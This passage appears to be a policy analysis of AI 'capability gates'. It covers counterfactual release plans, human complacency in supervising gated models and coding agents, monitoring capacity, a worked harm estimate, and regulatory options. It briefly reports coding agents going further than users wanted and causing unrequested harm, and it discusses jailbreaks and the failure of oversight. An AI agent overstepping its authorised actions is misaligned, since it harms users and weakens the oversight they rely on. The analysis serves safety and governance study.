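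The two possibilities also differ in how easily a company can correct a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within days and return it with a better classifier. Moonshot can't recall copies of its weights or add the missing protection to them. If a gate leads a company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, the company can't undo the release after finding an error in its tests of the gate.

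### What companies would have to disclose

In each of these cases, the company has not published its release plans for the model without the gate. The table lists what would help most.

| Release | Disclosure that would help to establish the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Launch dates and computing forecasts drawn up in April, and what managers planned to do if the classifiers failed |
| Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | The share of harmful requests that each version blocks, measured on the same test as for Fable 5 |
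| GPT-5.6 | The release plan before the government's request, and the reasons for the request |
| Astra | The planned release date before 7 August, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice, including any version of the gate it rejected |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Why Google restricted access, and what would allow a wider release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whether Moonshot had decided to publish the weights before it filtered the data |

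Documents written before the company knew how well the gate worked are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. Once a model is on sale, its developer has good reason to say both that it would never have released the model without the gate and that the gate made little difference to its plans. An early launch plan with one date for a working gate and another for a failed one would show directly how much time the gate saved.

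Even complete plans would show only what the developer would have done. Estimating how much danger the release added would also require knowing how soon attackers could have obtained a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed a related test that would rate a jailbreak as less severe if existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offered the same abilities. Commey recommends estimating the added danger separately for each group of users, because a release may greatly help a petty criminal even if it barely helps a foreign intelligence service.

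## Check whether people supervise less once a gate is in place

A gate can also increase risk after release if people watch the model less closely because they believe the gate has made it safe. Three groups supervise a model in use. The developer's staff look for misuse and strange behaviour across all customers. A business that builds the model into its work decides how much of the output its employees check. An individual user may have to approve actions taken on their computer by an AI agent, a model that can run commands and change files.

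Supervising less is sometimes reasonable. If a developer deletes a model's virology module, its staff can move some of their time from virology requests to other work. But the gate doesn't justify checking less carefully for problems outside its field, such as a wrong invoice or a deleted database.

### What people do when a machine is also watching

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system too rarely and missing failures as a result.

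*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with a flight simulation. Each of 24 adults had to simultaneously keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks and watch four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges in every ten-minute block. A computer corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the others. The researchers warned participants that the computer was not completely reliable, but told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

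For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, people with the alternating computer missed fewer than 20 per cent of the faults it left to them, while people with the consistent computer missed far more. Those whose computer always caught 9 faults did no better than those whose computer always caught 14, so frequent failures alone did not keep people watchful. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the consistent computer improved but still missed more faults than the others.

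In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects already. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed 5 of the last 24. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those 5, and people working with the robot found 3.3.

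The researchers expected people with the robot to spend less time on each board and look at less of it, but found no significant difference in either. They suggest these people looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. A company that measures only how long its reviewers spend on each review could therefore miss a loss of attention.

People still missed far fewer defects with the robot than without it. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects in the session. People working with the robot missed 1.7, and would have missed about 0.8 if they had stayed as alert as those working alone. The offset share was therefore only about 0.05.

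But the robot and the people were looking for the same defects. Suppose the boards also had a kind of fault that the robot could not detect, and people became just as inattentive to it. They would miss 34 per cent of those faults instead of 15 per cent. A capability gate creates the same danger in every field it doesn't cover.

Complacency depends on working conditions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to other tasks that compete for attention. A 1996 experiment found that people check more when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite that experiment in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to support auditing AI developers' staff.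 The results with the alternating computer suggest that an employer could also keep reviewers alert by planting harmless failures at unpredictable times. This would also show how many of the planted failures reviewers catch.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Much of the recent evidence about users comes from Anthropic's reports on its own coding agent, Claude Code. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the agent is safe with fewer interruptions. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent.

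A high approval rate doesn't prove neglect, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they may have been saving their attention for larger decisions.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Still, the decline fits Anthropic's observation that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

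Anthropic has reduced permission requests in two ways. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and websites the agent can reach. In the company's internal tests, sandboxing cut requests by 84 per cent because the agent could work within those limits without asking. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

The other is auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user checks risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Most users on those plans will therefore, by design, approve far fewer actions themselves.

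In the experiment, removing human approval once auto mode was in place would have made little difference to safety. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers had rejected only 6 of those 116, so the two together would have let 110 through. The testers alone let 910 through. Removing human approval would therefore have cancelled less than 1 per cent of the protection that auto mode added.

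A careful user, however, could be worse off with auto mode. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. Someone who would have caught 95 per cent of such actions would let more than three times as many through by relying on auto mode. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

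Many users had stopped supervising the agent before auto mode became the default, so for them it added a check. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose the mode themselves, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

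Experienced users more often let an AI agent act without approval, but they also interrupt it more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for the most experienced users. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

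Experienced users may be giving less attention to routine steps and more to moments when something looks wrong, which would be sensible. People who use an agent hundreds of times may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files.

### Businesses that deploy the model

Some businesses have moved their checks from individual actions to finished work. Adobe and Nuro, for example, run agents in auto mode and have engineers review the completed code, according to Anthropic. This protects them only if the engineers review the code properly.

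*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult that can become. The study covered 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each developer completed. By April 2026, developers were making 2.09 times as many changes as before. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

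Human review did become thinner, as the table shows.

| Share of code changes | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Over roughly the same period, the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number with a written human comment therefore rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. People were reviewing more code in total, but a smaller share of it.

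These figures don't show that reviewers became complacent. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to handle, and they may have run out of time. After He and colleagues allowed for differences between developers, months and sizes of change, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. But the company relied on automated review to keep up, and late in the study it began letting some changes through without human approval.

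A gate could also reduce the supervision each piece of work gets without making anyone more trusting. If a bank uses a gated model for three times as much work but has only 50% more reviewers, each reviewer has twice as much to check.

The steady share of reversals is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that less human review did no harm, because a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem. The share also doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. A steady share of a growing total means more reversals. He and colleagues estimated that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reversals as before and 1.8 times as many changes overall.

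### The developer's own staff

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is a counterexample to the idea that a gate leads to less supervision. Along with the classifiers, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and other companies' platforms. It said it would use the data only for safety, log every time an employee looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help staff find attacks spread over many requests and correct the classifiers when they block harmless requests.

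The gate and closer monitoring therefore began at the same time. OpenAI also added monitoring while strengthening Astra's safeguards. Both companies were preparing to release more dangerous models and knew that their gates could fail, which gave them a reason to watch more closely.

A classifier can also make monitoring easier, because each time it steps in, it flags a request that may be worth examining. But staff still have to review the stored traffic and alerts. Suppose a classifier steps in during 3 per cent of a million daily sessions. If staff can examine 3,000 of those 30,000 sessions, 90 per cent of the alerts go unexamined unless the company has a reliable way to sort them.

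Developers also have to supervise the models they use internally, which often lack the public gate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that employees may use versions without the usual safety filters, and that Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer that relaxed its internal monitoring because the public version had a gate would be less protected where the gate did not apply. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but leave them wide discretion over what to include.

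Some developers' staff are reading less of what AI produces. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

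Over the same period, people continued to review about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI use, so tracking only that figure would have missed the decline. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have had less time for each line. Private work at AI companies may follow a different pattern, and the data contain no evidence that gates caused the decline.

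A developer might test its gate less often after several months without an incident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to rocket seals on earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. This is an argument by analogy from organisations that suffered disasters, so it can't show how often organisations become less careful in this way or how often that ends badly.

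### How to tell a shift of attention from neglect

In models of how people monitor machines, attention often depends on the likely value of the information and the effort needed to get it, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains. Checking a reliable system less often can therefore be sensible. It becomes neglect when people miss failures that would have justified the effort of checking.

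The same change in behaviour can fit either description, so each of the signs below needs a second piece of evidence.

| Sign | More likely a sensible shift | More likely neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Less review time per action | Reviewers spend the time they save on riskier actions | Reviewers approve risky actions as quickly as routine ones |
| Fewer monitoring staff per million requests | Better tools help staff find as much misuse as before | Use has outgrown the team, and it finds a smaller share of planted misuse |
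| Longer gaps between tests of the gate | The model, the gate and the known attacks have not changed | The developer has changed the model or loosened the gate since the last test |
| Unexamined alerts | Staff check a random sample and find almost nothing harmful | The backlog is growing and nobody knows what it contains |

Staff numbers can be misleading unless compared with use. If a developer goes from 50 monitoring staff to 80 while its traffic grows from 100 million to 400 million requests, it has 60 per cent more monitoring staff, but the number per million requests has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

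To find out whether a gate caused a change in supervision, a business can compare fields that the gate covers with fields that it doesn't. Suppose employees check 60 per cent of a model's security work and bookkeeping, and the business then adopts a model with a hacking gate. If they now check 40 per cent of the security work but still check 60 per cent of the bookkeeping, they may be responding sensibly to the gate. If both rates fall to 40 per cent, employees may be trusting the gate to prevent mistakes it was never meant to prevent, or they may just have more work. Records of how much each person has to check would help to separate those explanations.

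Reviewers can check work without noticing its problems, so counting checks isn't enough. Planting errors in the work shows whether reviewers catch them. Bodkin and colleagues propose a further test for AI developers, in which auditors ask staff to explain, without help from AI, work they have approved. If staff would fail on a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5 per cent, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits.

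## Estimate the net effect of a gate: a worked example

A gate removes some of the harm from each use of a model, while wider release and looser supervision add harm. To estimate which effect is larger, an assessor can follow five steps:

1. Name the harms the model could cause, and choose a unit and a period, such as dollars per year.
2. Separate the harms the gate reduces from those it doesn't.
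3. Estimate exposure with the gate, and exposure under each course the developer might have taken without it.
4. Multiply exposure by harm per user, and add up the total for each case.
5. Vary the uncertain inputs to see which of them change the answer.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates misuse harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage if it does. A test of the gate may measure only the chance of success. But in the nine models of hacking risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), AI also raised risk by increasing the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack.

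Existing methods can also leave out the change in exposure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk with no model, an ungated model and a gated model, which are the right cases to compare. But it assumes a fixed number of misuse attempts each year, so its calculation can't show what happens if a gate leads to wider release and more people attempt misuse.

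### The three cases

Every number in this example is invented. A developer has given a new model to 1,000 vetted users. The developer could now sell the model to a million people, with a gate that blocks 99 per cent of the misuse harm. On average, a vetted user causes less misuse harm than a member of the public, because vetting keeps out most criminals. Other harm, such as bad medical advice, is the same for every user.

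| Release | Users | Misuse harm per user | Other harm per user | Total harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 150 |
| General, without the gate | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,100,000 |
| General, with the gate | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 110,000 |

If the developer would otherwise have sold the model to everyone without a gate, the gate cuts harm by a factor of ten. If it would otherwise have limited the model to its vetted users, the gated release multiplies harm by about 730.

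A perfect gate would still leave 100,000 units of harm from the model's ordinary mistakes, because that harm grows with the number of users. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) expect the same pattern for accidents such as harmful health advice. Perfecting the gate would prevent only 10,000 units of harm, and the developer could prevent as much by making ordinary mistakes a tenth less harmful.

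### The break-even probability

An assessor rarely knows what the developer would have done, but can estimate the chance, p, that it would have released the model to everyone without a gate. The expected harm without the gate is then

p × 1,100,000 + (1 − p) × 150

The gate lowers expected harm if this is more than 110,000, which happens when

p > (110,000 − 150) ÷ (1,100,000 − 150) = 0.0999

The break-even probability is therefore about 10 per cent. In general, it is

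(harm with the gate − harm of limited release) ÷ (harm without the gate − harm of limited release)

People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about whether the gate reduces harm, because they may estimate p differently. The gate adds about 55,000 units of expected harm if p is 5 per cent and removes about 220,000 if p is 30 per cent.

The developer might also have waited and then released the ungated model. In that case, the gate lowers the first year's harm unless the wait would have lasted more than about 10.8 months.

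The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm with the gate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110,000 | 10% |
| The gate blocks all misuse harm | 100,000 | 9% |
| The gate blocks 90% of misuse harm | 200,000 | 18% |
| The gate blocks 50% of misuse harm | 600,000 | 55% |
| The gate fails completely for one month | 192,500 | 17% |
| People supervise the gated model less, which raises its other harm by half | 160,000 | 15% |
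| The gated model attracts twice as many users as the ungated one would | 220,000 | 20% |
| Other harm is 1 per user in all three cases | 1,010,000 | 50% |
| The limited release has 100,000 users | 110,000 | 9% |

The estimated net effect depends much more on how well the gate works and how much harm lies outside its field than on the size of the limited release, which hardly matters.

The row for a month of failure assumes that misuse rises at once, but a serious attempt may take months. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after someone found a universal jailbreak. Repairing the gate within a month would have avoided most of the damage. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

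Anterola and colleagues estimate that hacking with a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year with ordinary public access, $39.3 billion with safety filters and $0.32 billion with trusted access. Putting those figures into the formula gives a break-even probability of 58 per cent. This is much higher than in the invented example because Anterola and colleagues assume that filters leave more than half of the harm.

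That assumption is a guess, as they make clear. Their estimate of the world's total cybercrime losses is also very uncertain, ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, but it doesn't affect the break-even probability because it changes all three figures in proportion. An assessor with limited time should therefore measure how much misuse gets past the filter before trying to improve the estimate of total losses.

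An assessor who runs thousands of combinations of inputs still needs judgement to choose the input ranges. Commey tested 2,048 combinations in his model of open-weight release. Keeping the AI model under controlled access was the best policy in 8 per cent of them with narrow input ranges and in 32 per cent with wide ones. A claim that a gate reduces harm "in 80 per cent of scenarios" therefore means little unless the assessor can defend the ranges.

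### The cost of releasing earlier

Suppose the developer would have released the same gated model anyway, but finishing the gate early moves the public release from six months after vetted users got access to two months after. The public then has the model for four extra months, which adds about 36,600 units of harm at the yearly rates above.

Defenders also lose four months in which they could have used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they finish before the model becomes public and before attackers find a substitute:

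chance = D ÷ (D + A) × (1 − exp(−(D + A) × t))

D is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, A is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the head start in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release. The table uses two pairs of rates that Commey chose for illustration.

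| Head start | Fast defenders (D = 2.5, A = 0.95) | Slow defenders (D = 0.5, A = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 6% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

If finishing in time would prevent 100,000 units of harm, losing four months adds about 28,000 units of harm with the fast defenders and 4,000 with the slow ones. Delay therefore prevents the most harm when defenders are ready to use it. Both figures assume that attackers can use the model's full abilities from the day it goes on sale, and they would be lower if the gate stopped them from doing so.

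### What the example omits

The example leaves out the benefits of using the model. If each user gained 0.2 units of benefit, the gated release would bring 200,000 units of benefit and cause 110,000 units of harm. It would then be better than either alternative, whatever the value of p. This holds as long as the benefit exceeds about 0.11 units per user, although the people who benefit may not be those who suffer the harm.

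Some benefits also reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive use of AI out of their main estimate. If defenders used AI to prevent three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the cost of ungated public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. A gate that also blocked the defenders' work would lose some of that gain.

Rivals' releases can make a gate less valuable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open model adds little risk if it offers only abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Suppose 80 per cent of the misuse in the invented example would have happened anyway with a rival's model. Ungated release then adds only 300,000 units of harm and gated release adds 102,000, so the break-even probability rises to 34 per cent. If the rival's model would also have caused 80 per cent of the other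 harm, the break-even probability returns to 10 per cent.

Comparing each release only with what rivals already sell can make every release look harmless while the total harm grows. If ten releases in a row each add 5 per cent to the existing harm, the total rises by 63 per cent. Williams and colleagues warn that safety standards could erode gradually in this way.

Rare catastrophes could outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the gated release also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with a billion units of harm, its expected harm would nearly double, to 210,000 units. An assessor would learn almost nothing about that risk from several years without a disaster.

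Expert forecasts are one source of figures for such risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

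If 0.3 per cent is the risk when developers withhold such models, the break-even probability is about 11 per cent. But the 0.4 per cent figure includes the effect of DNA screening. A gate without screening would probably reduce the risk less, so the break-even probability would be higher.

### Forecasts made before the gate is ready

Before anyone knows whether the gate works, an assessor could estimate p for a real release by asking forecasters when the developer will release the model to the public if the gate passes its tests, and when it will do so if the gate fails. The difference between the answers is an estimate of how much the gate speeds up release.

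Most existing forecasts don't estimate what Anthropic would have done without a gate. For example, before Fable's launch, Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* (2026) gave a 32 per cent chance that the public would first get a model of that level in June, and a 14 per cent chance that it would be November or later. But the question covered models from any company, with or without a gate.

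The wording of a market's question can also change the result. According to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, the market price for a public release of Mythos before August fell from 92 to 10 per cent on the day Fable launched, because neither a public Fable nor a restricted Mythos counted. Another market, on Polymarket, counted any public model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", according to the rules reproduced by Struct. Someone who used these prices to study the gate could conclude that Anthropic had released the model or that it hadn't, depending on the market they chose.

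Even well-worded forecasts can be badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. An error of that size in p would reverse the conclusion of the invented example, where the break-even value of p is 10 per cent.

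Forecasters can also expect a capability to arrive later than it does. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model did so within months of the survey.

### Comparing developers and fields

Suppose one company finishes a gate, and its usual wait between training a model and releasing it to the public falls from six months to two. Over the same period, a company without a new gate shortens its wait from six months to five. If the first company's wait would also have fallen by one month without the gate, the gate shortened its wait by three months.

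This comparison is misleading if the first company's launch made the second one hurry, because the gate would then have sped up a rival as well as saving the first company four months. Companies that build gates may also differ from those that don't. For instance, they may already have been planning a wide release. There are too few leading developers for such differences to average out.

Comparing fields within one company avoids some of these problems. If a company finishes a hacking gate before a biology gate, an assessor can check whether the company loosens access only for models whose main danger is hacking. But many models are dangerous in both fields, and the company may hold them all back until the biology gate is ready.

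Published risk estimates are also hard to compare. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they measure added risk against a world without modern AI or against the models already on sale. Two companies could therefore report different risks for equally dangerous releases.

### Staged rollouts

A developer could give a gated model to half of its business customers, chosen at random to avoid self-selection, three months before the rest. It could then compare how much each group uses AI and how carefully each group checks the AI's work.

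Such a trial measures how customers respond, but not whether the gate led the developer to release the model. It can also miss rare misuse. If one account in 100,000 causes serious harm, a trial with 10,000 accounts has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. A developer may also watch a small trial more closely than it will later watch a million users, which would make the gate look safer than it is.

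### Internal decision records

The most direct evidence of p is an early launch plan with separate dates for a working gate and a failed one.

If a plan gives no release date for the case where the gate fails, managers may have decided never to release the model without a working gate, or they may simply have assumed the gate would work. Staff who expect regulators to read their records may also sound more cautious in them than they would be in practice. Even a company that sincerely plans to wait might abandon that plan when a rival launches, so an assessor should check whether the company kept to similar plans in the past, including plans for models it never released.

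## Write rules that allow for the response

A regulator rarely knows what a developer would have released without a gate, but some rules can limit the harm from a release without that knowledge. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that only a small group of vetted users can access today, and wants to sell it to 2 million people with its virology module deleted. The table gives invented figures for the harm the model would cause in a year.

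| Harm | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, per user | $50 | $2 |
| Hacking, per user | $20 | $20 |
| Ordinary mistakes, per user | $10 | $10 |
| Total per user | $80 | $32 |
| Total for 2 million users | $160 million | $64 million |

Three current texts set detailed rules for releases like this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice, gives makers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does much the same and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

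### Limit the total risk

A regulator could limit the total harm it expects from a release, instead of approving it because one safeguard passed its test. With a limit of $40 million a year, the developer could sell the gated model to 1.25 million people, or the ungated one to 500,000. Every new user counts towards the limit, so the limit directly addresses wider release. It also accounts for looser supervision, provided the estimate of harm includes the mistakes that people stop catching.

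The weakness is that nobody can estimate a model's total harm accurately, and a company that estimates its own risk has a reason to choose a low figure.

The European Commission's code comes closest to this option. A company that signs it may release a model only if it finds each serious risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for attackers who get past its safeguards. But the company decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must define their limits in advance, so they can't adjust them freely when a release decision is due, though a company may still update its framework if it records the change and informs the EU's AI Office.

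SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no limit on risk and, as Delaney and colleagues note, no minimum standard for a company's plan. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also leave out widely spread harm. They count only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical model's ordinary mistakes could cost $20 million every year without meeting either definition.

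### Credit a gate only in its own field

Under this rule, a developer that deleted the virology module would get no credit for reducing the risks from hacking or from the model's ability to act without supervision. In the example, the gate removes 96 per cent of the harm from biological misuse but only 60 per cent of the total harm. A company could no longer use the 96 per cent figure to justify releasing a model whose main remaining danger is hacking. The rule could also protect oversight, because a bank that bought the model could not cite the missing virology module as a reason to stop checking the model's bookkeeping.

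The European Commission's code largely works this way. Companies must separately assess the risks from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation, as well as any other serious risks they identify.

A strict version of the rule would ignore some benefits. For instance, removing a model's hacking knowledge might limit the damage it could do if its developer lost control of it. A better rule would give credit in a second field only when a test in that field shows an improvement.

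### Add users in stages

The developer could start with 200,000 users and expand only if results meet conditions that it or a regulator set beforehand. These might cap the share of harmful requests that get past the gate and set a minimum share of the model's mistakes that business customers must catch. Staging therefore addresses both release and oversight. It needs a rule for stopping, because expanding on schedule regardless of the results would only slow the launch.

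The European Commission's code lists gradual expansion, based on monitoring, as one example of a safeguard. It also lets companies use a change in user access as a trigger for new tests, but it doesn't require either measure.

A small first stage can miss rare misuse, and patient attackers may wait for wider access. Staged release also stops working once a company publishes a model's weights. Guest and colleagues recommend that companies stay able to change or withdraw a deployment if serious problems appear. To follow that advice, a company would run a new model on its own computers first and publish the weights last, if at all.

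### Test the gate independently

Companies that sign the EU code must normally have independent evaluators test a model before release. Under the code, 20 working days is enough time for most tests. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the public model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. For a removable module, they need both versions because they can measure what the gate removes only by comparing the model with and without the module.

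Tests after release are necessary because companies change their gates. Anthropic loosened Fable's gates within months, and OpenAI planned to reduce interruptions from Astra's. Under the European Commission's code, a company that plans a change serious enough to undermine its case for release must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model.

A company can skip outside tests before release if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. To claim the second exception, it has to compare the two models' abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The comparison doesn't have to include the number of users, although a much wider release might still count as another reason to think the risk has grown.

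Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two state laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports. Companies must describe how they use outside testers and disclose how involved those testers were, but neither law sets a minimum amount of outside testing.

Independent testing takes time, and giving outsiders a model without safeguards risks leaks. Even a perfect test of the gate would not show how many more people will use the model.

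### Set a minimum for monitoring

A regulator could require one monitoring analyst for every 20,000 users, whatever gates the model has. A developer with 40 analysts could then serve up to 800,000 people. This rule mainly protects oversight, but it also slows expansion, since the developer has to hire more analysts before it can go past that limit.

Under a fixed ratio, a company gets credit for hiring analysts who find nothing but none for better tools. The regulator could instead set a minimum for results, such as finding 80 per cent of the misuse that testers plant, including misuse in fields the gate doesn't cover. Neither rule would apply to the developer's business customers unless their contracts included similar duties.

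None of the three texts has such a minimum. The European Commission's code requires staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate" to the risk. A company could argue that its gate has lowered the risk, so fewer staff are appropriate.

### Disclose the plan for a failed gate

Before a gate's final tests, a developer could file a confidential plan with the regulator that says what it will launch if the gate passes and what it will launch if the gate fails. The regulator could then judge whether the gate is making a new release possible.

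No current rule requires this. Under the European Commission's code, companies explain how they decided to release a model and what safeguards they plan for later models, but not what they would have done without the gate.

A company could also game the requirement by writing that it would otherwise release the model ungated, which would make its gate look valuable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and it's hard to prove that a company never meant to follow a plan. Regulators should therefore treat these plans as evidence to compare with the company's past conduct. They shouldn't let a release go ahead just because the plan describes a worse alternative.

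### Make the developer pay for harm

Liability and compulsory insurance make developers pay for the harm their models cause, whether it comes from wider release or looser supervision. If an insurer charged exactly the expected harm, insuring the hypothetical model would cost $80 per user without the gate and $32 with it. A developer that earned $40 per user before insurance would sell only the gated version.

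It would then probably sell that version to all 2 million people. Harm would rise from almost nothing to $64 million a year, so insurance wouldn't prevent the response to the gate. But because the company would pay for the harm, it would have a reason to reduce hacking and mistakes as well.

This works less well for the worst harms. A catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, and insurers have no past claims on which to base premiums. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. And a company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

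The New York State Senate's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fines apply to breaches such as failing to report an incident or follow the company's own framework, so they do not grow with the harm a release causes. The act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

### Whether current rules count exposure or behaviour

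The EU code lists the number of users, the release strategy and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk. Companies must describe how they expect people to use a model and update their report if a change in use seriously undermines their case for releasing it. A large rise in users or a collapse in oversight could therefore require a new assessment.

The code doesn't require companies to estimate how much of that change a gate caused. The European Commission does ask them to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model's full abilities available. But a company could assume 2 million users in both cases. The hypothetical gate would then appear to save $96 million a year, even if the company would never have sold the ungated model.

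SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require companies to report user numbers or changes in supervision. New York may find it easier to add these requirements, because developers covered by the RAISE Act must file a disclosure statement, and the new state office that runs the scheme can decide what information the statement contains. At present the act lists only items such as owners, addresses and contacts.

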